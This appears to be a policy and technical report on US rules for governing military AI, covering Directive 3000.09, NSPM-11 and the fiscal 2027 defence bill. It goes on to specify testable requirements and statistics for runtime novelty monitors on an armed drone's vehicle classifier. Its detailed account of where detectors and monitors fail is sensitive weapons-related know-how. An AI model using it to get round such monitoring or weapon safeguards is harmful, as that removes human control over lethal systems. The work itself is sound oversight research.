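The texts that contain or affect the governability principle differ greatly in legal weight. A statute binds the Department of Defense until Congress changes it. A presidential memorandum binds the department as an order that a later President can withdraw. A department directive binds the department's military services, commands and agencies. A memorandum from the Secretary of Defense is also an internal order, and the principles began as one, dated 21 February 2020.

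None of the internal texts directly binds the company that builds the classifier. The directive applies only to parts of the department. The company has to install a monitor if the contract requires one, so a program office that wants the weapon to recognise snow has to put that in the contract.

Outside the United States, the principle is even weaker. The 2023 political declaration is expressly non-binding. NATO's principles are part of a strategy, which is a political commitment and not a treaty. Each ally carries them out through its own rules, so an allied program office should look for its own country's document first. Britain, for instance, works to a standard of "appropriate human oversight" in the defence ministry publication JSP 936, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

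No treaty fills the gap. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote in mid-November that governments would meet in Geneva the following week to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Even if they decided to negotiate, states would have no duties under the treaty until they had agreed on a text and joined it.

| Text | Kind of document | Armed aircraft | Unarmed aircraft | Who can change it |
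| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Non-binding declaration | Guidance only | Guidance only | Endorsing states |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Alliance strategy | Through national rules | Through national rules | NATO allies |
| AI ethical principles, 2020 | Secretary's memorandum | Applies | Applies | Secretary of Defense |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Department directive | Applies | Excluded | Department leadership |
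| NSPM-11, 2026 | Presidential memorandum | Applies | Applies | President |
| Defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, Senate version | Bill | If enacted | Depends on the final wording | Congress |

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 made rapid adoption a priority. A strategy does not amend a directive, so weapons programs still had to follow the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary to issue an update to the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

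NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement is comparable to the governability principle, which NSPM-11 does not mention. It applies more broadly than the directive, since it also covers the unarmed aircraft and the early-warning classifier.

Two of the definitions matter for the snow flight. One is robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The department removed the word "robustness" from its "reliable" principle in 2020, and testing under that principle covers only the domain of use. The President's definition also covers conditions outside that domain. But NSPM-11 doesn't specify what level of performance a system must maintain, or whether withholding a label counts as maintaining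 it.

Controllability means being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct the system when necessary. Like the 2020 principle, this definition doesn't specify who monitors, though the wording more naturally suggests that people monitor the system than that it monitors itself. It also doesn't mention inputs. A developer could satisfy it with good logs, an alert operator and an off switch.

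NSPM-11 also complicates buying a monitor, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. A monitor that withholds labels on board under government-approved rules shouldn't conflict with this requirement, but one that the vendor can adjust or trigger remotely probably would.

The updated directive must be consistent with these policies, but NSPM-11 does not require the Secretary to keep or remove the governability sentence. If the new version omits paragraph 1.2.f, the principle will still exist under the Secretary's 2020 memorandum, but it will no longer be part of the review of autonomous weapons. Readers of the new version should also check whether it keeps the duty to stop or seek operator input and the monitoring of data inputs. Losing either of these would matter more for the snow flight than losing the principle,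 because they are more specific.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on a 30 November memo about a new command for drones and other unmanned systems, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners want "service-like authorities", including powers over acquisition. The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, but it gives the duties of designing, testing and monitoring weapons to the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command. A new command that bought its own weapons would not be on that list, so the rewrite would need to add it.

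### Speed and testing

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also says that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise. If that is right, delay can lead to civilian deaths as well as a loss of military advantage. The snow flight partly supports this view. A classifier retrained on snow is safer over snow than the desert version, which a unit may fly while the new one awaits approval.

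The case for keeping the testing rules starts with the consequences of weapon failure. In a 12 June letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also argued that American forces depend on allies for bases and airspace access, and that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to withdraw both. To provoke such a withdrawal, an adversary might try to cause an accident by manipulating a system that the department had fielded too fast.

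Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They include how the new directive will prevent friendly fire, how the department will balance rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation, and whether it has briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. The question on friendly fire also covers targeting recommendations from "AI-enabled decision support systems", so it applies to software like that on the unarmed aircraft as well as to weapons. He did not ask whether a weapon will recognise conditions it was not built for, although the department could hardly answer the first question well without discussing this.

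In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should not make such decisions in close ground combat, though he thinks autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as the open ocean. He also says that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Because human judgment alone failed in this case, his story supports warning people when the evidence does not fit.

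The two sides disagree less about testing than they appear to. NSPM-11 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for them. The sides disagree about how much of that work has to happen before a weapon goes into use, and which steps count as "unnecessary barriers". A good runtime monitor would make it less dangerous to field a weapon before testers have tried every condition. Testing would still be necessary, because testers would have to establish that the monitor works too.

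Congress may settle part of this by statute. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies but would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law. The department could then no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive.

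The draft is more detailed than the directive about what human judgment requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and the system must keep records of its target selection data and logic. It must also provide "adequate monitoring data" to the people controlling it, which is the requirement most relevant to the snow flight. On a reasonable reading, an operator whose display looks the same over snow as over sand does not have adequate data. A novelty detector could supply it, but so could raw video or a temperature reading, and the operator would then have to work out what those mean for the labels.

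The operator probably would not have time to do so. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026).

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might eventually show how often weapons go wrong in untested conditions. It could include only problems that someone had noticed, so a weapon without a monitor might have a cleaner record than one with a good monitor. The draft would also bar the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban would not cover early-warning software, which only reports launches by others.

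The committee took some of this language from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Neither bill binds the department unless Congress enacts it, and the same is true of the committee's draft, S. 4784. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists H.R. 8800 as the draft's House counterpart. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the defense spending bill, cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that it was not yet law when the committee wrote the summary. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and the provisions on autonomous weapons could change or be dropped before they do.

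If the draft's provisions survive, the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for ensuring, through testing, that weapons work "in realistic operational environments." But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

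## Turning the principle into a requirement that can be tested

Directive 3000.09 orders officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. The governability sentence needs them because testers have to know what to set up and what counts as failure. They can fly the aircraft over snow and see whether it gives a warning, but they can't set up "unintended consequences", because the phrase covers anything that nobody intended. A flight without any is also weak evidence, since the system may have avoided them or the flight may not have included difficult conditions.

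The sentence also combines several ideas. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that engineers need terms that cover one idea each, because they test each one separately. "Governable" covers both doing the intended job and shutting down when something goes wrong. Probasco suggested replacing it with "accuracy" and "safety", as NIST, the US standards agency, used them in a draft framework. Unlike the governability sentence, NIST's description of safety mentions "real-time monitoring", but neither sets any numbers. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, October 2026) still called for a common way to talk about military AI.

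### From unfamiliar input to harm

An unfamiliar input does harm in stages, and a monitor can sit at any of them.

| Stage | Over snow | What a monitor there could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar input | The camera sees a snow groomer | Whether the image, place and season resemble the training data |
| Wrong output | The classifier labels it "truck" | Whether the label fits the object's measured size and speed |
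| Wrong action | The aircraft attacks it | Whether the attack is within its limits, or an operator has confirmed the target |
| Harm | The driver dies | Whether images taken after the strike show a destroyed truck |

The phrase "unintended consequences" most naturally describes the last stage. Monitoring at the first stage leaves the most time to act but gives the weakest evidence that harm will follow.

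*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a prototype emergency braking system for cars that runs several such checks in a row. Its developers tested it in a simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a trained detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a novelty detector compares the image with the training data. The system then applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. The car brakes only after these checks.

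SMIRK's novelty check runs only after the detector reports a pedestrian, so it can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone but cannot help a pedestrian the detector missed, however strange the image. Similarly, a monitor that examines only labelled vehicles would never examine one the classifier had overlooked.

The later stages can work perfectly and still pass on an error. In a similar braking system in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), fixed logic controls the brakes and acts on whatever the learned detector reports, so a test of the brakes alone would not reveal a detector error.

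*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a related gap in safety arguments for automated cars. Developers state safety requirements for the whole vehicle but measure the performance of a component, often without connecting the two. Simple arithmetic can begin to connect them for the armed aircraft. Suppose it meets 1,000 unfamiliar vehicles in a winter, and its classifier labels 300 of them as military trucks that it may attack. A monitor that flags 95% of unfamiliar vehicles would miss about 15 of those 300, and one that flags 99% would miss about 3.

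This optimistically assumes that the monitor does equally well on all unfamiliar vehicles. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a monitor that relies on the classifier's own uncertainty will miss a new object that shares the features the classifier uses. The unfamiliar vehicles it misses may therefore be the ones that look most like targets to the classifier.

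### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A classifier can misclassify a familiar image and classify an unfamiliar one correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give examples of both in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Their network labelled an ordinary photograph of a frog "ship" but still recognised a cat after they raised the picture's brightness by a factor of four. Across the whole test set, accuracy fell from 94% on the original images to 80% when brightness was doubled, 55% when it was tripled and 38% when it was quadrupled. It isn't obvious at which of these levels the images became unfamiliar, so the people writing a requirement have to specify the level.

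They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could also simulate a perfect novelty detector that flagged all of those and nothing else. In 18 experiments with new kinds of object, it typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images, like the misread pickups in the desert, and their share depends on how many familiar images a test contains.

Novelty may not make a system perform worse. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a program that played Monopoly in SAIL-ON, an effort by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Independent evaluators introduced a change partway through a series of 100 games. Without any change, the program won 76% of its games. Under one hard type of change it won 82%, although it noticed that change in only 32% of trials. Under another it won 29%.

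Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. This standard fits the purpose of the governability principle better than judging a monitor by whether it flags unusual images, since a wrong label can kill someone and an unusual image does no damage if it is labelled correctly. It is also practical, because testers know the right answers.

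For a weapon, though, novelty matters even when the label is right, because labelling a target correctly in snow doesn't extend the weapon's testing or approval to snow. An unfamiliar situation may be safe, as Hodge and colleagues note, but the safety guarantees don't cover it. If the monitor flags a correctly labelled truck in snow, that counts as a false alarm if its purpose is to catch wrong labels, but as a correct warning if its purpose is to catch unfamiliar conditions. The contract has to specify which standard applies, or two testers could score the same flight differently. The best solution is to require the monitor to recognise listed conditions, and to have testers also count the wrong labels it misses.

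### The five-question test

A requirement is usable if it specifies what the system must recognise and how well, how it must respond and within what time, what evidence is needed, and how binding the requirement is.

The conditions have to be specific enough for a tester to recreate. SMIRK's developers limited the system to clear daytime weather on rural roads, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. They also listed boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders as examples of unfamiliar objects that it should handle.

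A requirement for how well a monitor detects problems needs both a true positive rate and a false positive rate, measured at the same threshold. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a NASA guide to finding flaws in metal parts, notes that an inspector who calls everything a flaw will find 100% of the flaws. Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, not just "a robust OOD detector". Even careful engineers can leave this out. SMIRK may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but its novelty detector is required only to reject false positives that do not resemble the training data, with no detection rate set.

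The time limit matters because a late flag may be useless. SAIL-ON's evaluators measured delay by counting the unfamiliar examples a system encountered before it reported a change. *NovPhy* (2023), which uses the program's measures, gives credit only if the system raised no alarm before the change. But DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* averages the delay only over trials in which the system detected the change, so a system that missed most changes could have an excellent average. Counting every late flag as a miss avoids this problem.

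Testers should also score the response separately from the flag. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives a system full marks for destroying the target and half marks for aborting in time, provided there are no friendly casualties. It treats the half mark as a sign that the system detected the novelty, but a system could abort for some other reason. The scheme also has no score for a failed mission with exactly one friendly casualty.

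Good evidence comes from people who didn't build the system. DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, criticised research in which developers invented the novelty for their own tests. DARPA planned for some teams to build the AI systems and for others to write software that generated surprises, which had to be hard for the AI teams to predict. A government team would check the results.

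A detailed technical document may not be binding, which is easy to overlook. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a Defense Department handbook, explains at length how to measure detection and false alarm rates when inspecting engines and airframes for flaws. But its first page of text warns that it "cannot be cited as a requirement", and that a contractor does not have to comply if someone does cite it.

The governability principle does best on this last question because the Secretary of Defense issued it as an order. It also names a response, disengagement or deactivation, but its only condition is "unintended consequences", and it specifies no time limit, rates or evidence. In SAIL-ON, by contrast, the department's own research agency set out to measure whether AI systems notice novelty, months before the department adopted the principle. But those measures applied to research projects, not to fielded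 weapons.

### A sample requirement for the vehicle classifier

A vague requirement might read: "The system shall robustly detect anomalous conditions and respond appropriately." The desert aircraft could meet this requirement with a light that comes on when the camera overheats.

A usable version could look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

> The monitor shall flag (a) vehicles of familiar types on ground at least half covered by snow, and (b) tracked civilian vehicles that are absent from the training data, on bare desert ground. It shall flag at least 95% of encounters of each kind and, at the same threshold, fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with familiar vehicles in summer desert. An encounter is one pass over one vehicle, however many images the camera takes. When the monitor flags a vehicle, the system shall withhold the label and alert the operator within one second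 of the first image. A later flag counts as a miss. An armed aircraft shall not attack a flagged vehicle unless the operator has identified it without using the label. Testers independent of the contractor shall show each rate at 95% confidence, separately for (a) and (b), on images the contractor has not seen. They shall also report how many wrong labels passed without a flag. The government shall not accept delivery until the system passes, and any change to the classifier, monitor or threshold requires a new test.

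Clause 1 separates the snow from the strange vehicles because, if testers photographed snow groomers only on snow, a monitor that detected only snow would pass both parts. The contractor can choose the method, so the simple check of position and date might satisfy part (a), though not part (b).

The definition of an encounter matters just as much. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to images, a monitor at that limit would give the operator three or four false flags an hour.

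### How many trials it takes

Suppose a monitor's true detection rate is $p$. If the trials are independent, the chance that it detects the novelty in all $n$ of them is $p^n$. To show a rate of at least $p$ at 95% confidence, testers choose $n$ so that a monitor at or below that rate would get through without a miss no more than 5% of the time:

$$p^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

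For 95% detection this gives 58.4, so testers need 59 trials. The same formula works for false flags if $p$ is the chance that a familiar input does not raise one. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, $p$ is 0.9999.

| What testers want to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| Detection rate of at least 90% | 29 |
| Detection rate of at least 95% | 59 |
| Detection rate of at least 99% | 299 |
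| False flag rate below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 (about 30,000) |

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 60, 300 and 30,000 for the last three rows. The first row matches NASA's standard for inspecting critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft, which requires 90% detection at 95% confidence. One accepted way to show this needs at least 29 flawed specimens.

These are minimum numbers, and a good monitor can still fail. One with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. Testers can allow one miss if they plan for 93 trials, which raises that monitor's chance of passing to 76% and gives the same assurance about the 95% rate, but they have to choose the plan beforehand. A contractor who may repeat the 59-trial test until the monitor passes has an unfair advantage, since a monitor with a detection rate of exactly 95% has about a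 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test images be independent. Fifty-nine images of one snow groomer on one morning are closer to one trial than to 59. At ten images a second, a program could film 30,000 familiar images in 50 minutes, but they might all show one road in one kind of light. Rare targets are a bigger problem. Probasco gives the example of a classifier that must recognise mobile missile carriers 99.99% of the time. To show this, the classifier would have to recognise missile carriers in about 30,000 independent images without an error, and few programs could collect that many.

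NASA had a milder version of this problem, because even 29 flawed specimens can be hard to make. Koshti and colleagues describe a method that works with as few as ten, because it uses the strength of each signal as well as whether it crossed the threshold. The method assumes that the signals follow a particular statistical distribution. Testers could apply it to a novelty detector's scores, but they would have to justify that assumption for each kind of novelty.

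The results hold only for the kinds of novelty in the sample. Fifty-nine detections in snow are no evidence about fog or snow groomers. The Monopoly program's detection rate ranged from 32% to 90% depending on the type of change. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that tuning a detector to the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made it worse at detecting others. Mixing the kinds together doesn't help, as *MIL-HDBK-1823A* illustrates with inspection data from four disks, where the "average" detection curve represents none of them. The sample requirement therefore needs 59 trials for snow and another 59 for unfamiliar vehicles.

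Testers can't get round this by sampling kinds of novelty at random either. To show that a monitor recognises 95% of all kinds, they would need to draw 59 from a complete list, and nobody has one. Testing with surprises that the developers can't predict, as in SAIL-ON, helps check whether a monitor has been tuned to the published conditions, but it doesn't give a detection rate for novelty in general.

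### Whether every system should meet the same numbers

A single set of numbers for the whole department would be a mistake. Probasco notes that the right balance between accuracy and speed for a system with a 1% error rate depends on whether it is lethal or recommends supplies, and on whether it works in peacetime or combat. The harm from a false flag also varies. On the unarmed aircraft, it takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time, but if a ship's defences hold fire because an incoming missile looks unfamiliar, the ship could be lost. SMIRK's developers faced a similar choice. They rated missing a pedestrian as a more severe failure than braking for nothing, but a driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian and has almost no chance to counteract needless braking.

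Each program can still set its own numbers. NASA fixes the detection rate for critical parts but sets no general limit on false alarms. Koshti and colleagues recommend that each program agree on a limit with the responsible technical authority as part of the test plan. The Defense Department could likewise require every program to answer the five questions but fix a minimum detection rate only for autonomous weapons. The under secretary who sets the directive's minimum thresholds for risk and reliability could also set that rate.

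A program office might then pick a number low enough for its product to pass. But if a contract requires only 60% detection, the officials who review autonomous weapons can question that figure and cite it as a reason to refuse approval, which they couldn't do if the contract just said "robust".

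## Building a monitor that recognises unfamiliar input

Checking position and date can't reveal a snow groomer parked in the desert, so the aircraft also needs a novelty detector that examines the images.

The detector should give an image a higher score the less it resembles the training data. Before the system enters service, developers score familiar images that they kept out of training and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed it.

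Developers set the threshold on familiar images because nobody can collect all the unfamiliar ones. This lets them control the false flag rate but doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. The number of held-back familiar images also limits how low a false flag rate they can set. With 1,000 images, setting the threshold at the highest score gives a rate of roughly 1 in 1,000.

The main families of detector differ in how they compute the score.

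### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax share, $1-\max_i p_i$. For an image labelled "truck, 83%", it is 0.17. A variant called the energy score uses the raw category scores $z_j$ directly:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The two sets of category scores that both gave the snow groomer "truck, 83%" have different energies. The energy is −4.2 for the scores 1, 4, 0 and 2, and 5.8 for the scores −9, −6, −10 and −8. A threshold between these energies would flag only the image that matches every category poorly.

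These scores take very little extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the $z_j$. However, they can miss a new object that strongly matches a known category. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, scores of this kind missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also tended to be high for familiar photographs that contained objects from several categories. For the same reason, a monitor using these scores might flag a truck towing a car across the desert.

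### Distance from familiar examples

Just before its last step, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same category tend to form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, relative to how widely familiar images spread:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's feature list, $\mu_c$ is the average feature list for category $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

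Suppose there are only two features and one category, with mean (0, 0), variances of 1 and 4, and no correlation. An input at (3, 2) has a squared distance of 3²/1 + 2²/4 = 10. The detector flags it because it exceeds the threshold of 9.21, which only 1% of familiar inputs exceed if they follow a normal distribution. An input at (2, 3) is just as far from the centre in ordinary distance, but it scores 6.25 and passes because the second feature normally varies more. An input at (1, 2) scores 2 and would pass even if the image showed a type of vehicle that was never in the training data, because the detector compares only these two numbers.

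A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't assume that features follow a normal distribution, which real features rarely do exactly. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested one on radar images of vehicles for US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They ran a reference set of familiar images through the classifier, scaled each feature list to the same length, and measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbour. They set the threshold at the distance that 99% of the reference images did not exceed. The detector flags a new image if its nearest reference image is farther away than that.

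The Mahalanobis method stores one average per category and one matrix. A nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search the whole reference set, but that set can be small. With 256 features per image, as in Rainey's network, the features of 10,000 images take up only about 10 megabytes.

Both methods fail when the features don't separate new objects from familiar ones. Training a network to tell known categories apart doesn't require it to keep the details that would distinguish a new one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A snow groomer's features could also fall in the middle of the truck cluster.

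It is also hard to predict which objects a detector will catch. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied stray marks and objects in 11,355 images, including photographs of skin. Among the marks and objects that were hard to detect, detectors typically did better on those similar in colour to the region the classifier relied on. The result held when the researchers swapped the colours artificially.

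### Disagreement between models

Developers can also train several networks that differ only in their random starting values, and flag images on which the networks disagree. For $M$ networks with softmax shares $p_m$, a common measure is

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the shares are more evenly spread. If two networks both give "truck" and "bus" 50% each, the two terms are equal and $I$ is zero: the networks agree that the image is ambiguous. If one gives "truck" 100% and the other gives "bus" 100%, the average is still 50–50, but $I$ is 0.69. Plain confidence in the averaged answer would treat the two cases alike.

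Results from Rainey and colleagues suggest why this method can work, though they did not test it. They trained 50 networks from different random starts. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% on new images of the kind used in training, but from 11% to 96% on radar images taken from a much steeper angle. The best and worst networks must therefore have disagreed about most of the vehicles in the steeper-angle images.

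Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, which may be too much for a small aircraft. The method also misses any image to which the networks all give the same wrong answer, and networks trained on the same desert images may well share their mistakes. Li and colleagues found that disagreement became less useful for detecting novelty as the familiar training data grew, because the data left less room for the models to differ.

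### Rebuilding the image or estimating its probability

The last family uses a separate model that learns what familiar images look like. An autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a short code and reconstructs it as $\hat{x}$. Its score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, which should be large for images unlike those it trained on. A density model estimates how probable an image is among familiar ones, and its score is $-\ln p(x)$.

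Either approach requires training a second model and running it on every image. A small autoencoder needs little compute, but a large image-generating model may need more than the classifier. The advantage is that the monitor doesn't depend on the classifier's features, so it could react to snow even if those features don't represent the ground.

An autoencoder can miss unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild, such as a smooth snowfield, which may be easier to rebuild than gravel. Density models have a less obvious problem because, according to Li and colleagues, deciding whether an image is unfamiliar depends on the ratio $p(x\,|\,\text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$, and a model of familiar images supplies only the denominator. In one experiment, they deliberately made a density model fit familiar data worse, and it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

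### How much detectors catch

Research papers on novelty detection often count familiar images as the "positive" case, so a "false positive" is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepted. This usage could mislead a contract officer. A "false positive rate of 60% at 95% true positive rate" means the detector caught 40% of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, compared 22 detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. Their networks learned to identify foods, such as types of almond or wheat, and then received images of other foods, of non-food objects such as glass and stones, and of unrelated scenes. Because flagging 5% of good products is usually unacceptable in practice, they also measured detection at a false flag rate of 1%. These are the detection rates for five of the methods, averaged over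 two kinds of network and four tasks:

| Detector | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM (patterns in the network's inner layers) | 45% | 63% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34% | 42% | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32% | 42% | 64% |
| Energy | 21% | 30% | 33% |
| Largest softmax share | 12% | 18% | 24% |

Even GRAM, the best detector, missed 91% of wood pellets on the almond task at the looser 5% setting. The ranking may not hold for other images. Krumpl and colleagues think their uniform backgrounds and lighting favour feature-based methods, and that other methods work better on varied photographs.

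*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides an even harder test, using 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 categories. The best combination of eight classifiers and 21 detectors caught less than 36% of these images when 5% of familiar images were wrongly flagged. On 14 older test sets, the most accurate classifier caught between 52% and 99%, exceeding 95% only on a set of plant photographs. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers report the best detector for each set, while a program office has to choose one before it knows what the aircraft will meet.

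There is less evidence on overhead images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* notes that novelty detection in remote sensing has received relatively little attention, and *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls existing methods and benchmarks poorly suited to it. The broadest test, *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses 157,674 satellite, drone and infrared images in 189 categories. Simple confidence scores did better than most methods that need special training. But average performance fell by about 20–30% when conditions such as viewing angle, height or resolution changed, and by about 30–40% when the type of sensor or platform changed. Detectors often flagged known categories as unfamiliar in these new conditions. The benchmark counts such flags as errors, but they would be correct for part (a) of the sample requirement, which covers familiar vehicles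 on snow.

Results for radar can look better than they are. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a system that recognises targets from their radar echoes while an adversary is jamming the radar. The system accepted 99.75% of known targets, and ranked a random unknown target as stranger than a random known one 90.53% of the time. The second figure combines all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many unknown targets the system would catch at any one of them. The system rejected unknown targets using a method called OpenMax. In Krumpl's benchmark, OpenMax had almost the same ranking figure for non-food objects, 90.45%, but missed 80% of them at a 1% false flag rate.

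### Flags and wrong labels

Rainey and colleagues also tested whether their detector's flags coincided with classification errors. They trained the networks on simulated radar images with heavy noise added, and examined four of them closely.

| Test images | Share flagged | Share labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
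| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones from similar angles, although the networks labelled the clean images more accurately. On those real images, the counts imply that it flagged 23–56% of the wrong labels and 14–29% of the correct ones, depending on the network. The researchers conclude that novelty detection cannot be used as a measure of the classifier's performance.

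Plain confidence is a strong baseline for catching wrong labels. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely outperformed the largest softmax share and similar simple measures. Confidence can still be unreliable, as the Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting system showed.

A monitor can look for both unfamiliar input and wrong labels. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave each image a novelty score and a confidence score, and accepted a label only if each score passed its own threshold. This worked better than a single score, but the novelty score added little when the unfamiliar images resembled familiar ones, as a snow groomer resembles a truck. They also found that a change in training could improve novelty detection while making wrong labels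 harder to pick out, so a program office should measure the two separately.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue for predicting unsafe behaviour directly. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes made the controller's inputs very unlike its training data, yet the pole stayed up. Their monitor predicts the system's path over the next few moments and computes how close it will come to breaking a stated limit, such as a tilt of 12 degrees. They tested how well it predicted collisions for simulated race cars and a small model car.

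This would suit limits on where the armed aircraft may fly or fire, but not the labelling problem. The monitor assumes perfect knowledge of the map and obstacles, whereas the labelling problem is uncertainty about what the object below the aircraft is. The monitor also adjusts its margin of error by comparing earlier predictions with what happened. A car can detect within seconds whether it has hit something, but an aircraft may never receive data showing whether the vehicle it labelled was a truck.

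### What DARPA's programmes measured

DARPA has funded two large efforts on this problem. One, Assured Autonomy, aimed to keep checking the safety of vehicles that use machine learning, both during design and in operation. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the programme's first 18 months. The monitor on a small Boeing test aircraft detected an obstacle during taxiing, and the aircraft steered round it. The monitor also detected when the camera was obscured or its images were noisy, and the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. Another team's monitor, on an Army ground vehicle, measured how far the system had departed from a mathematical model of its behaviour. Vanderbilt University built monitors from autoencoders, with thresholds calibrated on familiar data, and evaluated them in a driving simulator and on an underwater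 vehicle.

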